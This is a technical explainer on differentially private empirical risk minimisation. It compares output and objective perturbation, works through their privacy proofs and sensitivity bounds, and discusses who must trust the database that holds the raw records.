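# Input and output perturbation in differentially private empirical risk minimisation, and who must trust the database

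## Empirical risk minimisation, differential privacy and the three parties

Differentially private empirical risk minimisation fits a statistical model to personal records while limiting what anyone can infer about one person from the result. All methods for doing this add random noise somewhere between the records and the published model. Where they add it affects the model's accuracy and determines who sees the records without noise. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed differential privacy, the definition behind these methods, in 2006, and the US government used it for its 2020 census release. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is official guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

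### What training computes

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model parameters w that minimise the average loss over the training records, often with a penalty on large w. For n records z₁, …, zₙ and a vector w of d parameters, the function to minimise is

J(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, zᵢ) + (Λ/2)‖w‖²

The loss ℓ(w, z) measures how badly a model with parameters w fits the record z. The norm ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w, and the number Λ sets the strength of the penalty, which makes the model less likely to fit quirks of its training set.

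A record is usually a pair (x, y) of features and a label. Ridge regression predicts a numerical label as the weighted sum w·x and uses the loss ½(w·x − y)². Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label, coded +1 or −1, and uses the loss log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). This loss is small when w·x has the same sign as y, and when the signs differ it grows with the size of w·x.

The simplest case has no features. Suppose 10,000 people each hold a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of last year's nights on which they took a sleeping pill. The model is a single number w, the loss is ½(w − z)², and there is no penalty. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives the average of the 10,000 numbers. An average seems about as harmless as a published model can be, so it is a good test case.

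The privacy proofs lean on the shape of J. A function H is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph:

H(αu + (1−α)v) ≤ αH(u) + (1−α)H(v) for every α between 0 and 1.

It is Λ-strongly convex if the inequality still holds after subtracting (Λ/2)α(1−α)‖u − v‖² from the right-hand side. Its graph then curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature Λ. Such a function has exactly one lowest point, and a small change to the function moves that point only a little. Adding the penalty (Λ/2)‖w‖² to any convex loss makes J strongly convex, so the penalty matters for privacy as well as for overfitting.

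Two further conditions concern single records. The loss is G-Lipschitz if ‖∇ℓ(w, z)‖ ≤ G for every w and z, which limits how much one record can influence the parameters. It is M-smooth if ‖∇²ℓ(w, z)‖ ≤ M, which limits how fast that influence changes with w. For logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1, G = 1 and M = 1/4, by the derivatives in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009). The gradient of squared loss, (w·x − y)x, grows with the prediction error, so no finite G exists unless w is bounded. Fukuchi, Tran and Sakuma (2017) therefore restrict the parameters to a bounded region in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization with Input Perturbation*. In the averaging example, w and z both lie in [0, 1], so G = 1 and M = 1.

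### Why the exact minimiser leaks

Suppose an analyst publishes the exact average of 10,000 people's numbers, 0.3124, and somebody already knows every number except Ana's. The known numbers add up to 3,123.4 and all 10,000 add up to 3,124, so Ana's number is 0.6.

Subtraction can reveal one person's data even to someone who doesn't know everyone else's. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 across 25 employees, then hires one more and announces an average of $505,000. Anyone who reads both announcements can work out that the new employee earns $630,000.

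Models with many parameters give way to much the same arithmetic. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider an attacker who holds the trained parameters, knows how the developer trained them and has all the records but one. The attack uses the fact that at the minimum of J the gradients cancel. For linear, ridge and logistic regression (with the labels recoded as 0 and 1 for logistic regression), write rᵢ for the model's prediction on record i minus the true label. The gradient of the loss on that record is then rᵢxᵢ, and the minimiser w satisfies

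Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ + nΛw = 0.

The attacker can compute every term in this sum except the missing record's. If v is the total of the known terms, the missing term is rx = −v. If the model has an intercept, the first entry of every feature vector is 1, so the first entry of the equation gives r = −v₁. Dividing by r gives the features, x = v/v₁. The label is the model's prediction on x minus r. The same calculation gave Ana's number, with the intercept as the only feature.

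The attack needs no prior knowledge of the missing record, and Balle and colleagues stress that it works equally well whether or not the model overfits. It fails only if the model predicts the missing label perfectly, because then r = 0 and the record has no effect on the model. Logistic regression never predicts a label perfectly, so the attack always works on it.

Balle and colleagues concede that their attacker is unrealistic. They study it because a defence that holds against someone with this much knowledge also holds against anyone with less. Weaker attackers can do damage too. Das and Mishra (2024), in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning*, cite a 2012 result by Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith, who mounted reconstruction attacks on the outputs of a large class of ERM algorithms, including linear and logistic regression.

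Some classifiers expose some people in the training data more than others. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that an ERM solution is a combination of training records near the decision boundary, the surface that separates the two predicted classes, so replacing one of those records can change the classifier completely. Strictly, this describes support vector machines, whose loss max(0, 1 − y w·x) is exactly zero for records well on the correct side of the boundary, so only the other records determine the model. In logistic regression, every record has some influence.

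Kernel methods are even worse for privacy. They classify a new point x by its similarity to the training points, using a formula of the form f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢk(xᵢ, x), where k measures similarity. Evaluating f requires the xᵢ, so publishing the model means publishing training records.

### The definition and its rules

Call two datasets neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

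Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Some authors instead call datasets neighbours when one consists of the other plus one record. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so the two conventions differ by at most a factor of 2 in distance (Vadhan, 2017, *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*).

The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 for ε = 1. If δ = 0 and ε = 1, an attacker who knows all the other records and considers two candidates for Ana's record equally likely can be at most 73% sure of either one after seeing the output. Preventing an attacker from telling two candidates apart is a demanding standard, and Balle and colleagues found that values of ε too large to meet it can still prevent an attacker from reconstructing a record from scratch.

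The exact minimiser fails the definition for every ε, so training needs some randomness. Without it, training on D yields some vector w with probability 1. If training on the neighbour D′ yields a different vector, the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ for the set S = {w}, which is false for any δ below 1. Rounding the answer would have prevented the subtraction in Ana's case, but it still fails the definition, because there are always neighbouring datasets whose averages fall on either side of a rounding point, and for those one person's record still changes the output with certainty.

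The definition deliberately excludes some harms. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but they would have risen whether or not that smoker took part, so the study has not breached the smoker's privacy under this definition.

How much noise an algorithm needs depends on sensitivity, the largest change in a computed quantity when one record is replaced. For a vector-valued function f it is

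Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all neighbours D and D′.

Replacing one number in [0, 1] with another changes the average of n such numbers by at most 1/n, so the average of 10,000 has sensitivity 0.0001.

The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus independent normal noise on each coordinate, with standard deviation

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

for ε up to 1. To see why it works, let u be the component of the noise along the line joining f(D) and f(D′), and let those two points lie a distance Δ apart. Comparing the two normal densities at the released point gives a log-ratio of (2uΔ + Δ²)/(2σ²). This grows without limit as u grows, which is why Gaussian noise can never satisfy the definition with δ = 0. It can only make large ratios rare. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the formula gives σ = 4.84Δ, and the log-ratio exceeds 1 only when u exceeds about 4.74 standard deviations. That happens about once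 in a million draws, comfortably inside the allowance of one in a hundred thousand.

The allowance δ has to be far below 1/n, because an algorithm can satisfy the definition and still publish whole records. The survey *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (2014) describes one that publishes each record in full with probability δ, independently of the others. On neighbouring datasets its output differs only if it publishes the differing record, which happens with probability δ, so it satisfies the definition with ε = 0. At δ = 1/n it exposes one person per run on average.

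With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.00001, a mechanism that publishes each record with probability δ would expose somebody in roughly one run out of ten, so a δ ten times smaller than 1/n is not especially cautious. Vadhan asks for a δ that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. A δ of 0.00001 is tolerable here because the Gaussian mechanism doesn't fail in this way. When its noise lands far out in the tail, the ratio of output densities on neighbouring databases usually exceeds e^ε only slightly, and no record is published.

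Under the post-processing rule, anything computed from the output of an (ε, δ)-private algorithm A, without going back to the records, is also (ε, δ)-private. This is because, for a fixed function F and a database D, F(A(D)) lies in a set T exactly when A(D) lies in the set of outputs that F maps into T, and the definition of (ε, δ)-privacy already applies to that set. A randomised F is a random choice among fixed functions, and averaging over the choice preserves the inequality.

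The rule applies only to computations made after the noise is added. If Ana adds noise to her number before sending it, anything later computed from her message keeps whatever protection the noise gave. Noise added at the end does not protect the raw number that the recipient already holds.

By the composition rule, releasing the outputs of an (ε₁, δ₁)-private and an (ε₂, δ₂)-private algorithm run on the same records is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-private. Analysts who train several models to find a good value of Λ and then count only the last one therefore understate the privacy loss. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat this tuning as a separate source of privacy loss and give a private procedure for it.

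### Who holds the record, and when it can leak

The definition concerns an algorithm and its output but does not specify who runs the algorithm. Dwork and Roth describe differential privacy as a promise that a data holder makes to a data subject. This promise protects the subject only if the holder is trustworthy, because the holder has the raw data from the start.

Fukuchi and colleagues distinguish three parties. Each contributor owns one record, the database collects the records and trains the model, and the model user receives the model. All parties agree on ε and δ beforehand. Each contributor then sends in a record once, possibly with noise added, and has no further part. Fukuchi and colleagues chose this arrangement with smartphones in mind, whose connections are too unreliable for the database to query them repeatedly.

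A contributor's record can leak when it reaches the database and again when the database publishes the model. Model privacy, meaning differential privacy of the released model, protects contributors from the model user. Protecting a record when it reaches the database requires local differential privacy, under which each contributor's message must itself be differentially private.

Encryption and access controls keep intruders away from the database, but the people who run it can still read its contents. Fioretto and colleagues point out that outsiders can also infer an individual's data from a statistic published by a perfectly secured system.

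*DP-UTIL* (2021), a comparison of private learning methods, lists five places to add noise, which follow a record's path through training. Contributors can perturb their records before training (input perturbation). The database can add a random term to the function it minimises (objective perturbation), or perturb the gradient at every step of an iterative minimisation, as noisy gradient descent does. It can also train normally and add noise to the finished parameters (output perturbation), or keep the model to itself and perturb only the predictions it releases. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) identifies the objective, the gradient and the output as three places to add noise in a single training algorithm, all of which the database controls. Only input perturbation can add noise before the database sees a record.

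The usual measure of how much the noise worsens the model is the excess empirical risk, the average training loss of the private model minus that of the best non-private model. For the 10,000 numbers, the excess risk of a released value w is half its squared distance from the true average.

Suppose the target in that example is model privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Whether the required noise is large depends on how accurate the average already is. If the 10,000 people are a random sample from a larger population, their average will differ from the population's by chance. Numbers in [0, 1] have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, reached when half are 0 and half are 1, so the standard error of the average is at most 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. Noise much smaller than 0.005 would add little to this sampling error, while noise much larger would become the main source of error.

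## Output perturbation: noise added to the finished model

With output perturbation, the database computes the exact average of the 10,000 numbers, 0.3124, adds one draw of Gaussian noise, and publishes the result. The average has a sensitivity of 0.0001, so at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the noise needs a standard deviation of 4.84 × 0.0001, or about 0.00048. This is roughly a tenth of the 0.005 sampling error. The variances of independent errors add, so the total error in estimating the wider population's average rises only from 0.005 to about 0.00502.

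The same noise defeats the subtraction attack. Suppose the database publishes 0.3127. Someone who knows every number except Ana's multiplies by 10,000, subtracts 3,123.4 and gets 3.6, which cannot be anyone's share of nights. The multiplication also scales up the noise, so the result is Ana's number, which is between 0 and 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 4.84.

All of this protects Ana only from the model user. The database holds every raw record, including her 0.6, and the exact average. It also draws the noise, and a contributor who sees 0.3127 cannot check that it did. Chaudhuri and colleagues state that their algorithms have access to the entire dataset, and contrast this with secure multiparty computation, in which several mutually hostile databases each hold part of the data and compute a joint result.

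### The algorithm and its proof

The sensitivity of an average is obvious. For most losses the minimiser of J has no formula, so one has to bound how far a single record can move it without solving for it. The algorithm of Chaudhuri and colleagues assumes feature vectors of length at most 1 and a loss with G = 1:

1. Find the vector w* that minimises J, penalty included.
2. Draw a random vector b whose density is proportional to exp(−nΛε‖b‖/2).
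3. Release w* + b.

The noise vector b is easy to draw because its direction is uniformly random and its length follows a gamma distribution with shape d and scale 2/(nΛε), which has mean 2d/(nΛε). In a logistic regression with 10,000 records, 10 parameters, Λ = 0.001 and ε = 1, the noise vector has an average length of 2. For a record with features of length 1, that typically shifts w·x by around 0.6, enough to turn a predicted probability of 50% into 65%. The loss of accuracy is much larger than for an average over the same number of people.

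The privacy proof depends on a stability lemma. If every record's gradient has length at most G and J is Λ-strongly convex, replacing one record moves the minimiser by at most 2G/(nΛ).

To prove it, let J and J′ be the objectives on two neighbouring datasets, with minimisers u and v. They differ only in one record's loss:

J′(w) − J(w) = (ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w, z))/n.

Each of the two gradients has length at most G, so the gradient of this difference has length at most 2G/n everywhere. The gradient of J′ is zero at v, so the gradient of J at v has length at most 2G/n. It remains to show that a point where the gradient of J is this small must lie close to u.

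This is where strong convexity enters. Subtracting (Λ/2)‖w‖² from J leaves a convex function H, and for any convex H the product (∇H(u) − ∇H(v))·(u − v) is never negative. Putting the quadratic back gives

(∇J(u) − ∇J(v))·(u − v) ≥ Λ‖u − v‖².

Since ∇J(u) = 0, the left-hand side is at most ‖∇J(v)‖·‖u − v‖, and so at most (2G/n)‖u − v‖. Dividing both sides by Λ‖u − v‖ gives ‖u − v‖ ≤ 2G/(nΛ).

Without strong convexity the last step fails, because a convex function can be almost flat over a long distance, and a small change to it can then move its minimiser far away. Unpenalised logistic regression is an extreme case. If some plane separates the two classes perfectly, the loss keeps falling as w grows and there is no minimiser, yet adding one mislabelled record can create one. Requiring strong convexity also rules out penalties such as the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, which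 many analysts use to set most parameters to zero.

For the 10,000 numbers, the loss itself has curvature 1, which takes the place of Λ, and the lemma gives a sensitivity of 0.0002. The true sensitivity is half that, because the lemma allows for two gradients of length G pointing in opposite directions, whereas the gradients here, w − z and w − z′, never differ by more than 1.

Privacy follows in a few lines. Suppose the algorithm releases w. On one dataset the noise must have been b = w − u, and on the other b′ = w − v. With G = 1, the ratio of the two densities is

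exp((nΛε/2)(‖b′‖ − ‖b‖)) ≤ exp((nΛε/2)‖u − v‖) ≤ e^ε.

The middle step uses the triangle inequality and the last uses the lemma. The bound holds for every possible output, so the algorithm is private with δ = 0. For other values of G, the noise has to be G times as large.

The argument uses only first derivatives of the loss, so it covers the Huber loss, which replaces the corner in the support vector machine's loss with a smooth curve. The theorem, as Chaudhuri and colleagues state it, does not cover the original loss.

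The Gaussian version adds independent normal noise to each parameter, with standard deviation

σ = (2G/(nΛ)) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The Gaussian vector's typical length, σ√d, grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the gamma-distributed length grows in proportion to d. At δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian vector is shorter when d exceeds about 23. In the logistic regression above, which has 10 parameters, its length would be about 3.1 instead of 2. With 1,000 parameters, it would be about 31 instead of 200.

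### Choosing the penalty

With a larger Λ, changing one record moves the minimiser less, so the noise shrinks in inverse proportion to Λ. A larger Λ also pulls the minimiser towards zero and away from the best fit. Both effects have simple bounds.

Let w₀ be a model whose accuracy the analyst would like to match. Since w* minimises J, J(w*) ≤ J(w₀), so the average loss of w* is at most (Λ/2)‖w₀‖² above that of w₀. As for the noise, J is level at w* and its curvature is at most M + Λ, so moving by b raises it by at most ½(M + Λ)‖b‖². With probability at least 1 − p, the length of b is at most 2d·ln(d/p)/(nΛε). Altogether the private model's average loss exceeds that of w₀ by at most

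(Λ/2)‖w₀‖² + 2(M + Λ)·d²·ln²(d/p)/(n²Λ²ε²).

When Λ is small compared with M, doubling Λ doubles the error from the penalty and cuts the error from the noise to about a quarter. The total error is smallest when Λ shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), and it then falls at the same rate.

Chaudhuri and colleagues turn this trade-off into a number of records. Suppose the records are a random sample and the aim is an expected loss on new records within a of w₀'s, with probability at least 1 − p. For logistic regression, output perturbation succeeds if n exceeds a constant C times the largest of these three quantities:

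- ‖w₀‖²·log(1/p)/a²
- d·log(d/p)·‖w₀‖/(aε)
- d·log(d/p)·‖w₀‖²/(a^(3/2)ε)

(Their δ is the failure probability p, not the δ of privacy.) The quantity with a² comes from learning from a random sample and would be there without any privacy. The two containing ε come from the noise. The one with a^(3/2) also depends on the curvature M of the loss. It follows directly from setting Λ = a/‖w₀‖², as their proof does, and requiring 2M·d²·ln²(d/p)/(n²Λ²ε²) to be at most about a.

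The a^(3/2) requirement usually determines the sample size needed. With d = 100, p = 0.05, ‖w₀‖ = 5, a = 0.05 and ε = 1, the sampling requirement is about 30,000 and the other two are about 76,000 and 1.7 million, before multiplying by C. As a shrinks, the sampling requirement grows faster than the others and eventually exceeds them, so in principle privacy no longer requires extra samples. With these numbers, that happens when a is about 0.000016 and n is about 300 billion. Objective perturbation avoids the a^(3/2) requirement, and it was generally more accurate in the experiments of Chaudhuri and colleagues.

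Rubinstein and colleagues independently applied output perturbation to support vector machines in 2009. Their accuracy bounds compare private and non-private classifiers trained with the same Λ. Such comparisons understate the accuracy lost to privacy, because an analyst who has to add noise will usually want a larger Λ, and raising Λ also reduces accuracy.

### Solvers that stop early

The lemma concerns the exact minimiser of J. In practice, solvers stop when the gradient is small enough or time runs out, and on two neighbouring datasets their outputs may differ from the exact minimisers in different directions.

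If the solver guarantees a small gradient, the sensitivity bound is easy to correct. Strong convexity, used as in the proof, implies that a point where the gradient has length at most γ lies within γ/Λ of the minimiser. The sensitivity of the solver's answer is then at most 2G/(nΛ) + 2γ/Λ. With 10,000 records and G = 1, an ordinary tolerance of γ = 0.0001 doubles the noise the algorithm needs, so an analyst who ignores the tolerance gets a weaker privacy guarantee than the one stated.

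Wu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, instead bound the sensitivity of the solver itself, stochastic gradient descent. It goes through the records one or a few at a time, each time moving w a small step against the gradient of the loss on those records. In the simplest case, they compare two runs on neighbouring datasets, with the same starting point and the same order of records. If the loss is convex and M-smooth and the step size η is at most 2/M, a step on a record that both datasets share never moves the two runs further apart. A step on the record that differs adds at most 2ηG to the gap. After k passes over the data, the gap is at most 2kηG, whether or not the solver is near the minimum.

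For logistic regression with η = 0.01, the solver's sensitivity bound is 0.02 after one pass and reaches 0.2 after ten. The lemma gave 0.2 for the exact minimiser with 10,000 records and Λ = 0.001. Stopping early therefore reduces the noise, much as a stronger penalty does, but in both cases the model fits less well.

The method is called "bolt-on" because the noise is added after an unmodified training run. Wu and colleagues observed that none of the major large-scale analytics systems had adopted private stochastic gradient descent, and they blamed low accuracy and the work of rewriting and running the private algorithms. Output perturbation avoids that work, and they built it into Bismarck, a system that trains models inside a relational database.

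Zhang and others did something similar in 2017 for ordinary gradient descent, which uses all the records at every step. With the penalty in place, a step of size η, at most 1/(M + Λ), multiplies the gap between two runs by at most 1 − ηΛ, and the differing record then adds at most 2ηG/n. A gap of 2G/(nΛ) or less therefore stays within that bound. If both runs start from the same point, the noise that suffices for the exact minimiser also suffices for gradient descent stopped at any step.

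In *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*, Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) object that the privacy analysis of Zhang and others depends on one particular solver, which limits the method's speed. They show how to combine output perturbation with any non-private optimisation method, including accelerated and stochastic ones that need far less computation.

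### Noise for the worst dataset

Sensitivity is a maximum over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, so the noise is just as large when changing any one of the actual records would barely affect the output. For an average of numbers between 0 and 1, this adds little unnecessary noise. Replacing any person's number with whichever of 0 or 1 is farther away changes it by at least 0.5, so every dataset has a neighbour whose average differs by at least half the maximum.

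With logistic regression, the excess noise can be much larger. Suppose again that there are 10,000 records and 10 features, with Λ = 0.001, and that the feature vectors have length 1 and point evenly in all directions. If the predictions are not too extreme, the loss alone has a curvature of about 0.02 in every direction. With Λ added, replacing a record moves the minimiser by less than 0.01, but the algorithm adds enough noise for a move of 0.2.

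The figure of 0.2 is still not far from what some dataset requires. If every other record has features that are all zero, the remaining record alone determines the model, and reversing its features moves the minimiser by about 0.1. The privacy guarantee has to cover this dataset, however unlikely it is. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove privacy without any assumptions about the data, and assume a random sample only for the accuracy bounds.

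The database also cannot safely measure how far replacing one record could move this particular minimiser and scale the noise to match. Ana's record might be the only one with a non-zero value for some feature. Replacing her record could then move the minimiser up to twice as far as any replacement could if her value were also zero, and the extra noise would reveal that her value is not zero.

### Lower error from repeated or better-analysed noise

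For a loss that is G-Lipschitz but not smooth, the quadratic bound on the cost of the noise is not available. A noise vector b can then raise the loss by as much as G‖b‖. Let R be an upper limit on ‖w₀‖ and write

θ = √(2d·ln(1.25/δ))/(nε).

With Gaussian noise, the penalty and the noise together add at most ΛR²/2 + 2G²θ/Λ to the empirical risk. The best choice of Λ reduces this bound to 2GR√θ. Because θ is small, √θ is much larger than θ. For example, with n = 10,000, d = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, θ is about 0.0015 and 2√θ is about 0.08.

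Vitaly Feldman, Tomer Koren and Kunal Talwar removed the square root in 2020 by repeating output perturbation in phases. They split the records into batches of decreasing size. The first phase trains on the largest batch and adds noise, which gives a rough model w₁. The next phase takes a fresh batch and penalises distance from w₁ instead of distance from zero. A good model probably lies near w₁, so this penalty can be much stronger without losing much accuracy, and a stronger penalty reduces the noise required. Each later phase does the same around the previous phase's model.

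The privacy guarantee is the same as for a single phase, because each record belongs to only one batch. Replacing a record affects the output of that batch's phase, and everything later is post-processing. The expected loss on new records exceeds the best achievable by an amount on the order of GR(1/√n + θ). In the example, 1/√n is 0.01, so the sampling error is now larger than the error from the noise, at least ignoring constants.

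That method needs δ > 0. Lowy and Razaviyayn concentrate on δ = 0, which they consider neglected, and add noise whose density falls exponentially in ‖b‖. For this case they proved the tightest bounds known at the time on expected loss for new records, with the fastest running times. They treat four classes of convex loss separately, according to whether the loss is smooth and whether it is strongly convex. When the loss is not smooth, they move any noisy model outside the ball of radius R back to its edge, so that the Lipschitz condition still applies to the model.

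Smoothness matters a great deal here. If J is Λ-strongly convex and M-smooth with gradients bounded by G, the average squared length of the noise is d(d + 1)·(2G/(nΛε))², and the expected rise in J is therefore at most about

2(M/Λ)(G²/Λ)·(d/(nε))².

This falls as 1/n². It measures the distance from the minimum of the penalised objective, so it excludes any error the penalty introduces.

Lowy and Razaviyayn also consider objectives other than the average loss. For example, an engineer may want a model that does well on its worst record, and so minimise the maximum of the losses. The stability lemma carries over, but one record can now change the whole objective rather than 1/n of it, so the bound becomes 2G/Λ and collecting more records no longer reduces the noise.

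### The shape of the noise

So far the noise has been either Gaussian or exponential in its length. Neither choice is forced, and even for Gaussian noise the usual formula asks for more than it needs to. Lowy and Razaviyayn use a formula that is valid for every ε, not just up to 1, and gives 4.61Δ, instead of 4.84Δ, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. There is also an exact condition, which Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms*, take as their baseline. Writing Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, the smallest δ for a given σ is

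δ = Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε·Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ).

Solving this numerically gives σ = 3.73Δ. For the average of 10,000 numbers at ε = 1, the options are:

| Noise | δ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, usual formula | 0.00001 | 0.00048 |
| Gaussian, formula used by Lowy and Razaviyayn | 0.00001 | 0.00046 |
| Gaussian, exact condition | 0.00001 | 0.00037 |
| Exponential, as in Chaudhuri and colleagues | 0 | 0.00014 |

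With a single parameter, exponential noise gives better privacy and accuracy than Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise compares better as the number of parameters d grows. Wei and colleagues proved that, for small enough δ, no noise with the same average squared length can achieve a lower δ as d tends to infinity. The condition on δ is mild, since the theorem covers any δ up to at least 0.65 at ε = 1 and up to at least 0.19 at ε = 16.

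The proof first shows that noise may as well be equally likely in every direction, because a record could move the output in any direction. In high dimensions, such noise behaves like Gaussian noise whose variance is itself random. The δ of Gaussian noise is a convex function of the variance over the range that matters, so by Jensen's inequality randomising the variance can only raise δ. The theorem gives no threshold for how large d must be. In some low dimensions, Wei and colleagues found noise shapes with up to 15% less mean squared error than either Gaussian or exponential noise, but the advantage shrank rapidly as d increased, and they do not recommend replacing Gaussian noise in general.

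Other researchers report far larger gains. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, propose "product noise", a vector with a uniformly random direction and a length distributed as the absolute value of a one-dimensional normal variable. By their analysis, at δ = 0.00001 its average squared length is smaller than that of the usual Gaussian noise whenever d is 14 or more, and about 127 times smaller when d is very large.

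Tests of output perturbation with product noise covered six datasets. On RCV1, a collection of news articles, a logistic regression with product noise at ε = 0.1 classified 95.64% of test cases correctly, compared with 93.79% for the model trained without privacy. At ε ≈ 0.003 its accuracy was 74.46%. With ten times that ε, the usual Gaussian mechanism reached 65.43% and the exact Gaussian mechanism 70.80%.

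These gains are very doubtful, because the claimed guarantee conflicts with the theorem of Wei and colleagues. As d grows, the average squared length of the noise that Liu and colleagues prescribe at ε = 1 tends to 0.18Δ² per parameter. Gaussian noise that small gives a δ of about 0.62. By the theorem, product noise cannot give a smaller δ in the limit, yet Liu and colleagues claim a δ of 0.00001.

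The problem probably lies in the step of the derivation where Liu and colleagues compare two neighbouring datasets by taking the ratio of the densities of the noise's length. The density of the noise vector has an extra factor of ‖b‖^(1−d), because a given range of lengths covers far more space at a large radius than at a small one. That factor differs between the two datasets, and with many parameters even a slight difference in length is enough for it to matter.

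An earlier mechanism by Ji and Li (2024) used noise of the same shape at a different scale, and Wei and colleagues found an error in its privacy proof. For 128 parameters, they computed an actual δ of 0.81 at ε = 0.1 and 0.9998 at ε = 8, compared with the 0.00001 claimed in the proof. Liu and colleagues had already dropped one of the mechanism's assumptions, that the noise vectors on the two datasets are independent and nearly perpendicular, but they kept the noise shape. Any mechanism that adds too little noise will produce accurate models, so test scores cannot show whether the privacy guarantee holds. For models with many parameters, Gaussian noise set by the exact condition remains the safer choice.

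## Objective perturbation: noise added to the function being minimised

With objective perturbation, the database adds the noise before minimising. It draws a random vector b, adds the term (1/n) b·w to J(w), and publishes the exact minimiser of the sum. The extra term tilts the function, which moves its lowest point.

For the 10,000 numbers, J(w) is ½(w − 0.3124)² up to a constant. The tilted function has derivative w − 0.3124 + b/n, so its minimum is at 0.3124 − b/n. If b is normal with standard deviation 4.84, then b/n has standard deviation 0.00048. Normal noise is symmetric, so subtracting it gives exactly the same distribution as adding it, which is what output perturbation does. Nobody who sees the published value 0.3127 can tell which method produced it. The database still holds Ana's 0.6 and still draws the noise itself.

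The two methods differ when the curvature of J varies between directions or between datasets, as it does in logistic regression.

### The algorithm and its proof

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed the method for logistic regression in 2008. The general version by Chaudhuri and colleagues assumes a linear model, feature vectors of length at most 1, G = 1 and an M-smooth loss:

1. Compute ε′ = ε − 2 ln(1 + M/(nΛ)). If this is not positive, raise the penalty strength Λ to M/(n(e^(ε/4) − 1)) and set ε′ = ε/2.
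2. Draw a random vector b whose density is proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2).
3. Release the w that minimises J(w) + (1/n) b·w.

The proof starts by running the algorithm backwards. At the released w the gradient of the tilted function is zero, so

b = −n∇J(w).

Anyone who knows the dataset can therefore compute the noise from the model. Since J is strongly convex, every b also gives exactly one w. For a fixed dataset, noise vectors and models correspond one to one, and the density of the model at w is

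(density of b at −n∇J(w)) × det(n∇²J(w)).

The determinant appears because the correspondence between noise vectors and models changes volumes. Where J curves sharply, many noise vectors lead to nearly the same model, so the probability density of models is higher there.

If Ana's record is replaced with another, the ratio of the densities at w before and after the change is a ratio of noise densities times a ratio of determinants. The proof bounds each ratio separately.

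The noise vectors that produce w on the two datasets differ by the difference between two records' gradients, which has length at most 2G = 2. The ratio of noise densities is therefore at most e^(ε′). This step depends only on the gradient bound and not on Λ, whereas in output perturbation the noise has to grow as 1/Λ.

For the determinants, let A be the matrix n∇²J(w) with Ana's record left out. The penalty gives A curvature of at least nΛ in every direction. In a linear model, one record adds c·xxᵀ, where c is at least 0 and, by smoothness, at most M. This multiplies the determinant by 1 + c·xᵀA⁻¹x, which is between 1 and 1 + M/(nΛ). Chaudhuri and colleagues bound the ratio by (1 + M/(nΛ))², which is exactly the amount that step 1 sets aside, so the whole product is at most e^ε.

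The 2008 proof compared only the noise densities and left out the determinants, an omission that Chaudhuri and colleagues corrected. Their squared bound is larger than necessary, since Ana's record and its replacement each multiply the same determinant by a factor in the same range, and the ratio of two such factors is at most 1 + M/(nΛ). *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Empirical Risk Minimization* (Wang, Kifer and Lee, 2018) uses this smaller bound.

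The allowance is usually small. In the logistic regression with 10,000 records, Λ = 0.001 and ε = 1, M/(nΛ) is 0.025, so the original version sets aside 0.049 of the privacy budget and the improved one 0.025. The allowance becomes a problem when ε, n or Λ is small. With the same 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, the original algorithm has to raise the penalty whenever Λ is below about 0.0005.

The proof uses second derivatives, so objective perturbation requires more of the loss than output perturbation does. For support vector machines, Chaudhuri and colleagues use the Huber loss, which has M = 1/(2h) when its curved section is 2h wide. Its second derivative jumps at two points, but the affected models lie on a finite set of hyperplanes, and the algorithm outputs such a model with probability zero.

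### Why the tilt does less damage

At the released model, the gradient of J has length ‖b‖/n. In the logistic regression with 10 parameters, b has an average length of about 21, so the gradient's length is about 0.002. The noise moves the model by a distance that depends on the curvature. If the feature vectors point evenly in all directions, the curvature is about 0.021 including the penalty, and the model moves by about 0.1. Output perturbation moves the model by 2 on average.

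If the data give no information about some direction, the only curvature there is Λ, and the model can move by about 2, as far as with output perturbation. But J is nearly flat in that direction, so the movement raises it only slightly. Output perturbation adds equally large noise in every direction, including those where J is steep. For the evenly spread data, the expected rise in J is about 0.0001 with objective perturbation and about 0.05 with output perturbation. An analyst using output perturbation would choose a larger Λ, which would narrow the gap, but the model would fit the data less well.

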